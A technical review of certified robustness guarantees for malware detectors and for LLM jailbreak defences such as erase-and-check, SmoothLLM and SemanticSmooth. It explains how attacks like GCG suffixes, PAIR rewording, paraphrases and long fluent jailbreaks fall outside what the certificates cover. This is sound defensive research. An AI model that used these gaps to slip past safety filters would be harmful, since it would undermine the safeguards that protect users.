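Suppose a detector cuts a 250,000-byte program into 489 chunks of up to 512 bytes, and its classifier labels them all malicious. The detector would still flag the program if an attacker overwrote one stretch of about 124,000 bytes or made one insertion of nearly 250,000 bytes. For the same program, RS-Del with *p* = 0.995 and *v* = 0.5 could certify robustness to at most 138 bytes of changes.

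Inserting bytes in the middle of a file would normally shift everything after them and change the contents of all the later chunks. To prevent this, the detector first pads the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size. Adding a new section then leaves the other sections' chunks unchanged.

The condition for insertions seems slightly too weak. If the last chunk of a file is only partly full, content added at the end may change that chunk's label as well as add new chunks. Changing a label from malicious to benign reduces the malicious lead by two votes, but the theorem counts only one. For example, a 1,000-byte program splits into two chunks of up to 512 bytes. If both are malicious, the condition certifies the program against 30 added bytes. But those bytes could turn the second chunk benign and create a third, benign chunk, so the detector would label the program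 benign by two votes to one. Padding prevents this only if the added content starts a new chunk instead of filling the old one. Adding a section also requires header changes, and a strict count would have to include them. These corrections amount to a few votes, so they matter mainly for small files.

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on programs of at most 1 MB. With MalConv as the base classifier and chunks of 512 bytes, ordinary accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% without smoothing. Certified accuracy was 94.9% against an insertion equal to 10% of the file's size, 85.6% at 50%, 43.1% at 90%, and zero at 100%.

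This radius bounds real changes to programs, including some that work well against unprotected detectors. Its main weakness is that attackers can add more content than the file originally held. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this and show that detection drops sharply once attackers do this. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the section-adding attack added a median of 2.10 MB, far more than a typical program in their dataset contained. When testing the same attack, Gibert and colleagues capped the added content in proportion to file size.

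The certificate also covers far fewer bytes if an attacker makes changes in many places. A two-byte change can straddle two chunks and so reduce the margin by four votes. The program with 489 malicious chunks would be certified against at most 122 such changes, a total of 244 bytes. An attack that relocates many pieces of code makes scattered changes like these, and Gibert and colleagues did not test such an attack.

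*DRSM* (Saha et al., 2024) adapted the same idea to MalConv, using continuous windows of a file, and found some robustness in tests against nine attacks, even to attacks outside the threat model. Huang and colleagues object to certificates for a single continuous patch because research on malware evasion seldom assumes such a limited attacker and many published attacks violate the assumption.

Gibert and colleagues also compared their method with RS-Del, using the MalConv network for both. In a test that combined several attacks, their detector caught 85.2% of the altered malware and RS-Del caught 66.0%. But they describe deleting each byte with a probability of 3%, whereas Huang and colleagues, who invented RS-Del, used 97% in their own attack tests. If the description is right, this version of RS-Del was far weaker than the original and its certified radius was zero. In that case, the comparison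 shows little about random deletion at the rates Huang and colleagues recommend.

### Certificates in feature space

Edit distance and chunk counts both measure changes to a file. A detector that works on extracted features can also have a certificate, but the certificate's radius measures changes in the features, and someone has to show which changes to a program those correspond to.

*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) applied randomized smoothing to malicious PDF documents. According to *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026), CertRob smooths features under constraints and prioritises them using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. The 2026 paper lists attacks on real files among those CertRob is meant to resist. This is the right goal, but smoothing under constraints does not achieve it by itself. The certified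 radius would bound real changes to a PDF only if the constraints allowed every combination of features that an attacker's edits could produce, including side effects.

Giri and colleagues published a certificate for Windows programs in April 2026. They describe each program with 2,381 numbers, such as counts of byte values and details of its sections and imported functions. To classify a program, they make 50 altered copies of this description. In their main design, they set 20% of the feature groups in each copy to zero and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They then classify each copy and take a vote.

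For the certificate, they use the radius formula for Gaussian noise from Cohen and colleagues. In their worked example, the classifier labels 90 of 100 copies malicious. After allowing for chance, they take 0.78 as a safe lower bound on the vote share, and with noise of 0.3 they get

*R* = 0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.78) ≈ 0.23.

They conclude that the label is provably stable for any change of less than 0.23, measured by the ℓ2 norm.

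A radius of 0.23 is hard to interpret as a change to a program. If one of the features is a raw count, adding a single item moves the description by 1, which is outside the radius. If the features have been rescaled, the changes that fit within the radius depend on the scale. Giri and colleagues never translate the radius into a change to a file, so it isn't clear that any useful change falls within it.

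The proof also has a problem. The formula holds when Gaussian noise affects every feature, because the noise then blurs any small change the attacker makes. Here, most features in a copy receive no noise. Giri and colleagues write that Cohen's approach does not directly apply to malware features, but use its formula anyway.

The certificate can fail, for example, when the base classifier looks at one feature and labels a copy malicious if the value is zero or at least 1. Suppose a piece of malware has the value 1. In 20% of copies the feature is set to zero, in 72% it stays at 1, and in 8% it receives noise, which pushes it below 1 about half the time. The classifier therefore labels about 96% of copies malicious, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.53. But if the attacker lowers the value by 0.01 to 0.99, well within that radius, the classifier labels the 72% of copies where the feature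 is unchanged as benign, and the final label becomes benign too.

The experiments don't make up for this. Giri and colleagues altered malware with a metamorphic engine, which rewrites a program's code while keeping its function. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the altered malware and the smoothed one caught 99.86%, so the rewriting barely tested the defence. A large difference appeared only when they also disturbed the features at random. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the unprotected detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. This is good evidence that the smoothed detector resists random disturbance, which was part of its training, but an attacker would choose the disturbance deliberately.

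In principle, a feature-space certificate can still rule out evasion by real programs, as Pierazzi and colleagues proved. But it is hard to find a set of feature changes that includes every change a working program could produce and is small enough to certify.

### Certified detectors in a common test

Most of these studies used their own data and attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. In July 2026, Ponte and colleagues published a benchmark of 30 detectors, all trained on the same collection of about 600,000 Windows programs. They scored each one on accuracy, performance on newer programs, robustness and speed. A feature-based detector built from decision trees ranked first overall and was also the most accurate and the most robust.

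Their robustness score is roughly the share of altered malware that a detector still catches, averaged over edit distances up to the largest that any attack produced. A score of 1 is perfect. The decision trees scored 0.80. The certified detectors were variants of four neural networks that read raw bytes, with six variants of each, based on random deletion, random masking or chunks:

| Base network | Score without certification | Scores of the six certified variants |
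|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

Every certified variant of BBDnn and MalConv was less robust than the network it started from. The variants of AvastConv all improved, as did five of the six variants of NGramConv, but from very low scores.

Ponte and colleagues suggest that voting may be the cause. When an attacker adds a lot of material from legitimate programs, many of the chunks or thinned-out copies consist largely of that material, and they outvote the rest. BBDnn may have had an unusual advantage because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file. Attacks that add megabytes may have put their content beyond that point, where it has no effect. An attacker who knew this could try to place the content earlier.

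The certified detectors also had an advantage because they faced only transferred attacks, which use files optimised against other detectors. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. Transferred attacks are often much weaker. In tests by Huang and colleagues on Sleipnir2, the attack that relocates code succeeded against RS-Del 56.7% of the time when optimised against it directly, and 0.4% of the time when transferred. Direct attacks would therefore probably widen the gap between BBDnn and its certified variants, and might remove some of the gains for AvastConv and NGramConv.

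Random deletion also made BBDnn slower. The speed scores imply that BBDnn with random deletion, using 100 copies of each file, took about 3 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, while BBDnn itself took about 0.02 seconds. Ponte and colleagues did not compute certified accuracy because it would have required about 4,000 copies per file.

None of this contradicts the proof behind RS-Del. A detector could catch every altered file within its certified radius and still have a robustness score close to zero, because the score covers edit distances of up to several megabytes and a radius of 137 bytes is less than 0.01% of that range.

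## What do certificates against jailbreaks guarantee?

RS-Del deletes bytes at random because the defender does not know which part of a file an attacker has changed. Prompts are much shorter than programs, so a defender can instead try many deletions one after another. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in erase-and-check, a certified defence that strengthens a prompt safety filter.

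### How erase-and-check works

Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker starts from a harmful prompt *P* and can only add tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. They define three perturbation sets, each containing the one before it:

- **Suffix.** The attacker adds up to *l* tokens at the end of *P*.
- **Insertion.** The attacker adds one unbroken block of up to *l* tokens anywhere in *P*.
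- **Infusion.** The attacker scatters up to *l* tokens anywhere in *P*.

Nobody could check even the suffix set member by member. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of length 20. Erase-and-check instead works backwards from the prompt it receives. For suffixes, it does the following:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, continuing until *d* tokens are gone.
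3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Erase-and-check defends against insertions by erasing every unbroken block of up to *d* tokens, and against infusions by erasing every combination of up to *d* tokens.

To prove this, suppose the attacker adds 12 tokens to the end of *P*, and *d* is 20. After the procedure erases 12 tokens, only *P* remains. If the filter flags *P*, erase-and-check flags the altered prompt, whatever the 12 tokens were. The same argument works for insertions and infusions, because one of the blocks or combinations that the procedure erases must be exactly what the attacker added.

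The theorem follows directly. For any set of harmful prompts and any addition of at most *d* tokens,

*share of altered prompts that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of unaltered prompts that the filter flags.*

The filter's ordinary accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore a certified accuracy for erase-and-check, and measuring it does not require any attacks.

Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one of its shortened versions is flagged, whereas randomized smoothing requires a majority. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify at most *d*/2 added tokens. Erase-and-check doesn't need a majority because it guards against only one kind of error, a harmful prompt that passes as safe.

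### What the filter contributes

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Llama 2, which they only instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of them. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the other 120. The certified accuracies were therefore 92% and 100%.

The researchers attacked the DistilBERT filter with a version of GCG, an automated attack that searches for a meaningless string to add to a request. Without any erasing, 12 added tokens cut the filter's detection rate from 100% to zero. With erase-and-check and *d* of at least 12, no string of that length can get a request past the filter if the filter flags the request on its own.

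But the theorem only guarantees the accuracy the filter already has, and AdvBench is an easy test of that accuracy because it contains trigger words and near-duplicates.

A filter that flagged everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the share of safe prompts that get through matters as much. With *d* = 20 in suffix mode, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and they were easy to classify, such as requests to explain supply and demand or describe the life of Marie Curie.

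The main cost is time. Suffix mode needs only *d* + 1 checks, but the number of combinations in infusion mode grows very quickly. With DistilBERT on one data-centre GPU, the average time per safe prompt rose as follows:

| Scattered tokens covered | Time per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 seconds |
| 2 | 0.32 seconds |
| 4 | 4.59 seconds |
| 6 | 28.11 seconds |

The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens. Removing up to six tokens from a prompt of that length gives about 6,500 versions, while doing the same to a 400-token prompt gives more than five trillion.

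### Twenty added words and one changed word

Suppose a filter has to block requests to close windows, and it flags "Please close the kitchen window". Treat each word as one token and let *d* be 20. If an attacker types the word "lamp" twenty times after the request, the new prompt is five times as long as the original but still in the suffix set. Erase-and-check removes the added words and flags the original request.

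"Could you shut the kitchen window?" is outside the set because erasing words from the end never produces the original, "Please close the kitchen window". Erasing words from other positions doesn't produce it either, because the paraphrase lacks "please" and "close". The paraphrase is therefore also outside the insertion and infusion sets, however large *d* is. "Please shut the kitchen window" is outside all three sets too, although it differs from the original by only one word.

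The theorem guarantees nothing about these paraphrases unless the filter flags them on its own. If the filter flags a paraphrase, that paraphrase can serve as *P*, and the certificate covers up to 20 words added to it. If not, erase-and-check might still flag the paraphrase because the filter flags a shortened version, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The certificate extends the filter's verdict on a request to longer prompts containing that request, while detecting other wordings depends on the filter. Kumar and colleagues mention changes to *P* itself as a subject for future work.

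The set also contains prompts that a filter should pass. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a safe one. Suppose a filter flags "Please close the kitchen window". Erase-and-check must then also block "Please close the kitchen window, said the sign, but who put it there?" because it begins with the flagged sentence, even though it does not ask anyone to close anything. A teacher who pasted in a pupil's request for a forged sick note and asked how to respond could get the same refusal.

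### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to language models. Their method votes on the model's answers instead of on a filter's labels:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each.
2. Let the model answer every copy, and have a judge decide which answers are jailbroken.
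3. Return one of the answers that agrees with the majority. A tie counts as no jailbreak.

The method exploits the fragility of GCG's strings. They worked on 98% of requests for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, two open models, but changing a tenth of a string's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. Ordinary requests usually still work with a few typing errors.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call *k*-instability: the attack fails if *k* or more characters of the added string change, and works otherwise. From *k*, the lengths of the prompt and the string, and the amount of noise, one can calculate the probability α that a single noisy copy defeats the attack. The whole defence then succeeds with probability

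Σ C(*N*, *t*) α*ᵗ* (1 − α)*ᴺ⁻ᵗ*, summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a success probability of 99.4%, while an α of 0.2 gives 3.3%. Voting makes a good defence better and a poor one worse.

This guarantee covers only attacks that noise breaks, not every altered version of a request, and a defender must already know that an attack has this property to use it. The definition is also very strict. Taken literally, it requires every string of the same length that differs from the attacker's in at least *k* places to fail. An attacker who finds two working strings of equal length that differ in at least *k* places disproves the assumption.

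A paraphrase doesn't depend on an exact string of characters. If a model answers "Could you shut the kitchen window?", it will probably also answer a version with two letters wrong. In that case α is close to zero, and the vote gives the same result as the unprotected model.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and concluded that it rarely holds in practice. As they changed more characters, the success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially instead of dropping to zero. For GCG on Llama 2, one of their fitted curves is

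*success rate* = 0.292 *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

Changing six characters lowers the attack success rate below 5%, but no number of changes lowers it below 1.3%. The certificate therefore assumes only that changing *k* or more characters defeats an attack with probability at least 1 − ε.

Their assumption is more realistic, but someone has to estimate *k* and ε from a particular attack on a particular model. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The result is therefore a forecast for attacks similar to the measured ones and does not guarantee protection against new ones.

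Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, offer a more general theorem of this kind. Their method, DR-Smoothing, adds noise to each copy and then repairs the text before the model answers. They prove that the majority will be refusals with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each copy with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*).

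For ten copies and ε = 5%, this comes to 89%. The theorem shows that voting helps a model that already refuses reliably, but it does not identify any set of prompts for which a model refuses that often.

### Voting over paraphrases

SemanticSmooth seems better suited to attackers who reword their requests. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced it as a defence against meaningless strings and fluent jailbreaks. A language model rewrites each copy of the prompt instead of adding typing errors. It may correct the spelling, change verb tenses, substitute synonyms, translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat the text. The protected model answers the rewritten copies, and the method takes a vote.

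Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) note in *Breaking the Assumptions* that SemanticSmooth has no certificate. RS-Del has one because its inventors could calculate how often random deletion leaves the same bytes from an original file and an altered one. SemanticSmooth has no comparable formula for paraphrases. Changing one word of a prompt might leave the paraphrases almost the same or change all of them, and an attacker can search for a word that has a large effect.

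A count of votes cannot fill this gap, because votes on one prompt's paraphrases support a conclusion only about that prompt. Pratap and colleagues calculate that if seven out of seven paraphrases of a prompt led to refusals, one could conclude with high confidence that more than half of all its paraphrases would.

Even a perfect paraphraser would not guarantee a refusal, because it would preserve the harmful request. Rewriting can help, for example when a summary removes a long fictional frame that hid the request. But it can also turn a request that the model would have refused into one that it accepts.

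### Certificates stated in token edits

Chen and colleagues derived certificates for safety filters that vote over copies of a prompt with randomly changed tokens. Suppose the filter flags 95% of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt. When an attacker changes the prompt, some noisy copies become less likely to occur and others more likely. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the flagged copies lose the most probability. Chen and colleagues find this case by solving a knapsack problem, which asks how to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. The certificate holds if the flagged copies still have enough probability in this case.

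On AdvBench, a filter based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 substituted tokens. A filter based on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41, but only for substitutions in a padded region that represents an added suffix. These radii are small, but AdvBench requests are also short. Kumar and colleagues count about 16 tokens per request on average, so two substitutions change an eighth of a typical request and can reverse its meaning, for example by replacing "close" with "open".

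Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report a much larger average radius of 14.6 tokens, but their proof does not support it. In their recommended setting, each copy of the prompt keeps a random 70% of its tokens, so a token substituted by an attacker appears in 70% of the copies. If the model changed its verdict whenever that token appeared, 70% of the votes would change, and a single substitution could reverse even a unanimous decision.

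The error is in the last step. Let ρ be the chance that a copy contains no altered token. The theorem requires the winning label's lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2 − 2ρ. For one altered token, ρ is 0.3, so by the proof's condition the lead would have to exceed 1.4, but a lead can't exceed 1.

Showing the model fewer tokens would make a genuine certificate possible. With 10% of tokens visible, the corrected condition could certify at most six substitutions, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a median of 28. In that setting, the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, about half its score with 70% of tokens visible.

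### How the defences did under attack

Lin and colleagues tested these defences with an adaptive version of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Here are the success rates on AdvBench, with the rate for ordinary PAIR in the row without a defence. The last column gives Vicuna's score on a test of following harmless instructions:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna on harmless instructions |
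|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 28% | 4% | 16% | 22% | 35.4% |
| DR-Smoothing | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 36.7% |

Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks, but its theorem doesn't explain why, since PAIR rewrites the request instead of adding a few tokens to it. It also halved Vicuna's score on harmless instructions, so it may have stopped attacks just by blocking a lot of prompts. SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing lowered that score much less. This evidence is limited because all four models are now old and the test used only one adaptive attack, run by the inventors of a competing defence.

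Chen and colleagues used a stronger attacker, who knew the model and the defence completely and added 20 tokens to each request. Against four defences that involve no randomness, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 2%. SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of the time, so the attack got past it about a third of the time. Robey and colleagues had found that their own adaptive attack was no stronger than an ordinary one.

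The true figure for SmoothLLM could be better than this because Chen and colleagues identified refusals by their wording. Robey and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes reply to a very noisy prompt by saying it isn't a valid question, and several judges misclassify that reply as a jailbreak. The figure could also be worse, because Chen and colleagues believe that the randomness hampered the search and that their attack missed many successful strings.

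Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models, without adapting them to any defence. The average success rate was 13.33% with no defence, 13.16% with erase-and-check, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 16.00% with SemanticSmooth.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence in place, so a defence could only improve the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38% and lowered it on Granite from 56% to 49%. Pratap and colleagues interpret the rise on Phi-4 as harm from the defence.

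These results are better evidence that the defences did little against fluent jailbreaks than that they made matters worse. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. Chance variation between runs or a quirk of the implementation must therefore explain why the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check added, and either could also explain the change on Phi-4.

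Pratap and colleagues let erase-and-check remove up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average). The success rate was the same each time, which fits the theory closely. In these prompts, the request is part of the story around it. Erasing more would have helped if each prompt had been a plain request followed by a long addition.

### Certified sizes beside published jailbreaks

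Added text is the only one of the four broad classes of rewording that these certificates cover to a useful extent:

| Class | Erase-and-check | A radius of two substituted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Covered if the request stays word for word and the addition has at most *d* tokens | Not covered, because the length changes |
| Paraphrase | Not covered | Covered only if one or two tokens change |
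| Changed framing | Covered only if the frame is a short addition to an intact request | Not covered |
| Changed encoding or language | Not covered | Covers a misspelling or two at most |

Erase-and-check covers more effective attacks than RS-Del, whose certified radius contained mainly attacks that hardly ever worked. The suffix set covered by erase-and-check includes 20-token GCG strings, which were a serious threat. Kumar and colleagues cite a result in which such strings cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to as little as 16%.

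But attackers can easily leave the set. The published jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected averaged about 400 tokens, about 25 times the length of an AdvBench request. Even if one of them contained the plain request word for word, a defender would have to find it by erasing text on both sides. A 400-token prompt contains 80,200 unbroken passages, and a false alarm on any one of them would block the whole prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless passage in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would block 99.97% of harmless prompts of that length. The real figure would be lower, because overlapping passages would tend to produce the same errors. Even with these false alarms, the filter would stop only attackers who had left the request word for word.

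## Can a perturbation set be defined by meaning instead of size?

A certificate that covers twenty added words but not the change from "close" to "shut" does not match what jailbreakers do. *S(x)* could instead contain every request that would serve the same purpose, or every program that does the same thing, regardless of the number of edits. But a proof needs an exact description of the set, and "serves the same purpose" is not exact. Researchers have tried several substitutes for meaning, and each excludes some inputs that belong in the set or includes some that do not.

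### Sets that are too narrow or too wide

Even a very large perturbation set can be narrow, in the sense that it leaves out inputs attackers would use. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adapted the random deletion behind RS-Del to texts of varying length, and the median size of its certified sets was up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports set sizes for similar tasks, where each extra word in the certified radius multiplies the size of the set by roughly ten million. At that rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude may amount to only about four more words.

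A perturbation set is too wide if it contains inputs with different true labels. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Changing one word turns "She likes the film" into "She hates the film". A certificate at radius 1 would guarantee that both reviews get the same label, which would be wrong for one of them.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment may depend on a single adjective. With the same deletion rate, their median certified radius was two words for film reviews and six for emails in a spam test, although both kinds of text averaged about 230 words. The radius is probably smaller for reviews because fewer words can decide whether a review is positive, not because the method is at fault.

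*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two errors. A classifier is too sensitive if its prediction changes when the true label does not, and too invariant if its prediction stays the same when the true label changes. A certificate rules out excessive sensitivity within its perturbation set. But if the set is wide enough to include inputs with a different true label, the certificate guarantees excessive invariance on those inputs.

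One model for recognising handwritten digits had a certified accuracy of 87% against any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The model agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50. The certificate's proof was sound, but certified accuracy compares the model's label with the original picture's label, so it misses errors where the edit changes the correct label.

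Adjusting the radius doesn't help if the distance ignores meaning. Suppose the original request is "Please close the kitchen window". Any radius large enough to include the paraphrase "Could you shut the kitchen window?" also includes the opposite request, "Please open the kitchen window", because it is closer to the original.

### Lists of permitted changes

A defender can instead list the changes that seem to preserve meaning. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) did this for film reviews. Each word had up to eight permitted substitutes and the attacker could replace every word, so the median review had 10³¹ permitted versions.

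There are too many permitted versions of the text to check one by one, so the method uses ranges. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest values that any permitted substitute could feed into the network. It then calculates the range of possible values at each later layer. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case allowed by the final layer's ranges, the network classifies every permitted version correctly.

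After training a network to keep these ranges narrow, they certified 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. The network was still correct on 75.0% after a search for damaging substitutions, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. An ordinary network was correct on 7.9% after the same search. Training for narrow ranges lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used randomized smoothing with random word substitutions as the noise, and reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on film reviews with BERT.

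These sets let an attacker replace every word of a review, far more than a radius of two words allows. But neither team proved that the substitutes preserve meaning. Both built their lists from word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, and Ye and colleagues say only that they expect the altered sentences to mean the same to a reader.

The lists also permit only substitutions, so a sentence with even one inserted word is outside the set. For example, a set that contains "Please shut the kitchen window" can't contain "Could you shut the kitchen window?", which has six words instead of five.

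*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduces a small language for describing other changes, including insertions and deletions. Each rule has a pattern to match, the allowed replacements, and a maximum number of uses. If one rule allows "Please" to be deleted once, and another allows "close" to be replaced once with "shut" or "fasten", the perturbation set for "Please close the kitchen window" has six members.

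Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on such sets and then tested them on every member. If the set is small enough, this amounts to a certificate for that input. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a later method, ARC, that certifies recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one word at a time) against such changes.

A rule could replace "Please" with "Could you", but someone would have to think of it in advance. No reasonable list of rules would turn the original request into a remark about the draught by the stove. The rules of Zhang and colleagues also can't build on one another, because each part of the text may change only once, whereas an attacker can reword the same text repeatedly. Jia and colleagues had good reason to rule out repeated substitutions, because repetition makes the meaning drift.

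### Whole branches of a PDF file

Lists of changes work better for files with a formal structure. The objects in a PDF document form a tree, whose root has main branches such as the pages and the metadata. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measures distance by the number of main branches an attacker changes. An attacker who inserts ten thousand harmless pages changes one branch, so the distance is 1. The pages branch alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of the features the paper's detector uses.

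They trained a detector to withstand any insertion or any deletion within one branch. They calculated ranges through the network, much as Jia and colleagues did, and proved that the detector would still flag 91.86% of malicious test files after any such insertion and 99.68% after any such deletion. Unlike the certified radius of Giri and colleagues, these guarantees cover changes an attacker can make to a file.

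Changes to several branches are outside the set. An automated attack that tried many random changes and kept the most promising ones eventually got every malicious file past this detector. It had to change as many as 475 features in a file, compared with 133 for an ordinary network, so the training made evasion harder.

Another attack moved malicious content into a harmless PDF, and the detector caught none of the 250 resulting files. A perturbation set built around known malicious documents does not include a malicious document made from a harmless one.

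### Distance between embeddings

A defender with a good measure of meaning would not have to foresee every change an attacker might make. Embeddings seem to offer such a measure, because texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. A defender could classify many copies of a prompt's embedding with Gaussian noise added, take the majority vote and calculate a certified radius, as Cohen and colleagues did for images.

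But attackers send text, so someone still has to show which texts fall within the radius. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues examined this question for Text-CRS, which represents a text as a sequence of word embeddings. The Text-CRS certificate for deletions limits how many embeddings change and how far the words move in total.

Suppose a text fills all *n* places in the row and an attacker deletes the first word. Each of the other *n* − 1 words moves forward one place, and the deleted word's place moves from the front to the back, which adds another *n* − 1. The total movement is 2(*n* − 1), but the certificate allows at most *n*. For a 20-word text, that is a movement of 38 against a limit of 20. Deleting a word near the end moves fewer words and may still be covered, but when a full row has more than two words, the method cannot guarantee robustness to deleting an arbitrary word.

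A single embedding for the whole text would avoid this problem. But the model that produces the embedding is usually a neural network too, and an attacker may find a slight rewording that greatly changes its output.

Nearby embeddings can also have very different meanings. Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used word vectors that had been adjusted to push opposites apart, presumably because ordinary vectors don't separate them well enough.

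Better embeddings would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With a perfect distance, every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. A defender could therefore filter requests without error by keeping one harmful and one harmless example and giving each new request the label of the closer one.

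### Reduction to a standard form

A defender can also convert inputs to a standard form before classifying them. If *N* is the conversion and the detector computes *f(N(x))*, then two inputs with *N(x′) = N(x)* always get the same label, because *f* receives the same input. This guarantee needs no radius and holds for any classifier *f*. For example, a filter that first converts text to lower case gives the same label however the text is capitalised.

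Malware researchers pursued a similar idea long before certificates for neural networks existed. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) describes malicious behaviour with templates. A template specifies the steps of a behaviour but leaves open details such as which processor registers hold the data. A program can therefore still match after its author has renamed the registers or put irrelevant instructions between the steps.

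*A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2007) gives a mathematical account of such detectors, based on simplified descriptions of what programs do. The paper defines a detector as complete for a kind of disguise if it catches every version of the malware that the disguise can produce, and shows that the 2005 detector is complete for some common disguises. This completeness result is close to a certificate with a perturbation set defined by function. But the proof covers only the disguises it names, and it assumes that the detector can correctly recover the program's instructions and structure, which malware authors try to prevent.

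Standard forms are harder to find for ordinary language. Jia and colleagues considered treating all permitted substitutes as the same word. If A can replace B and B can replace C, all three must then share one standard form. They found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would fall into a single group, which would be too wide because it would include "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no substitutes at all, so their groups would be too narrow.

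Ye and colleagues use such chains in SAFER, but cap each word's set of random replacements, normally at 100. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, all its words share the same set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote, as if the whole chain had one standard form. When they raised the cap to 1,000, a smaller network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88% to 68%, probably because the replacements blurred too many differences in meaning.

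Text in a reversible code has an exact standard form, the decoded text, but the defender has to know the code to recover it. A language model could try to rewrite every prompt in plain words, but two requests with the same meaning may produce different rewritings. The condition *N(x′) = N(x)* would then fail, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### A probability distribution over rewordings

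It may be easier to sample rewordings than to define the set of all of them. A defender can have a language model produce random rewordings of a harmful request and count how many get past a filter. If *n* independent rewordings all fail to get through, the defender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 1,000 rewordings, this is about 0.3%. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use this kind of guarantee for language models in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They add random text drawn from a stated distribution to prompts and bound the probability of an unbiased response.

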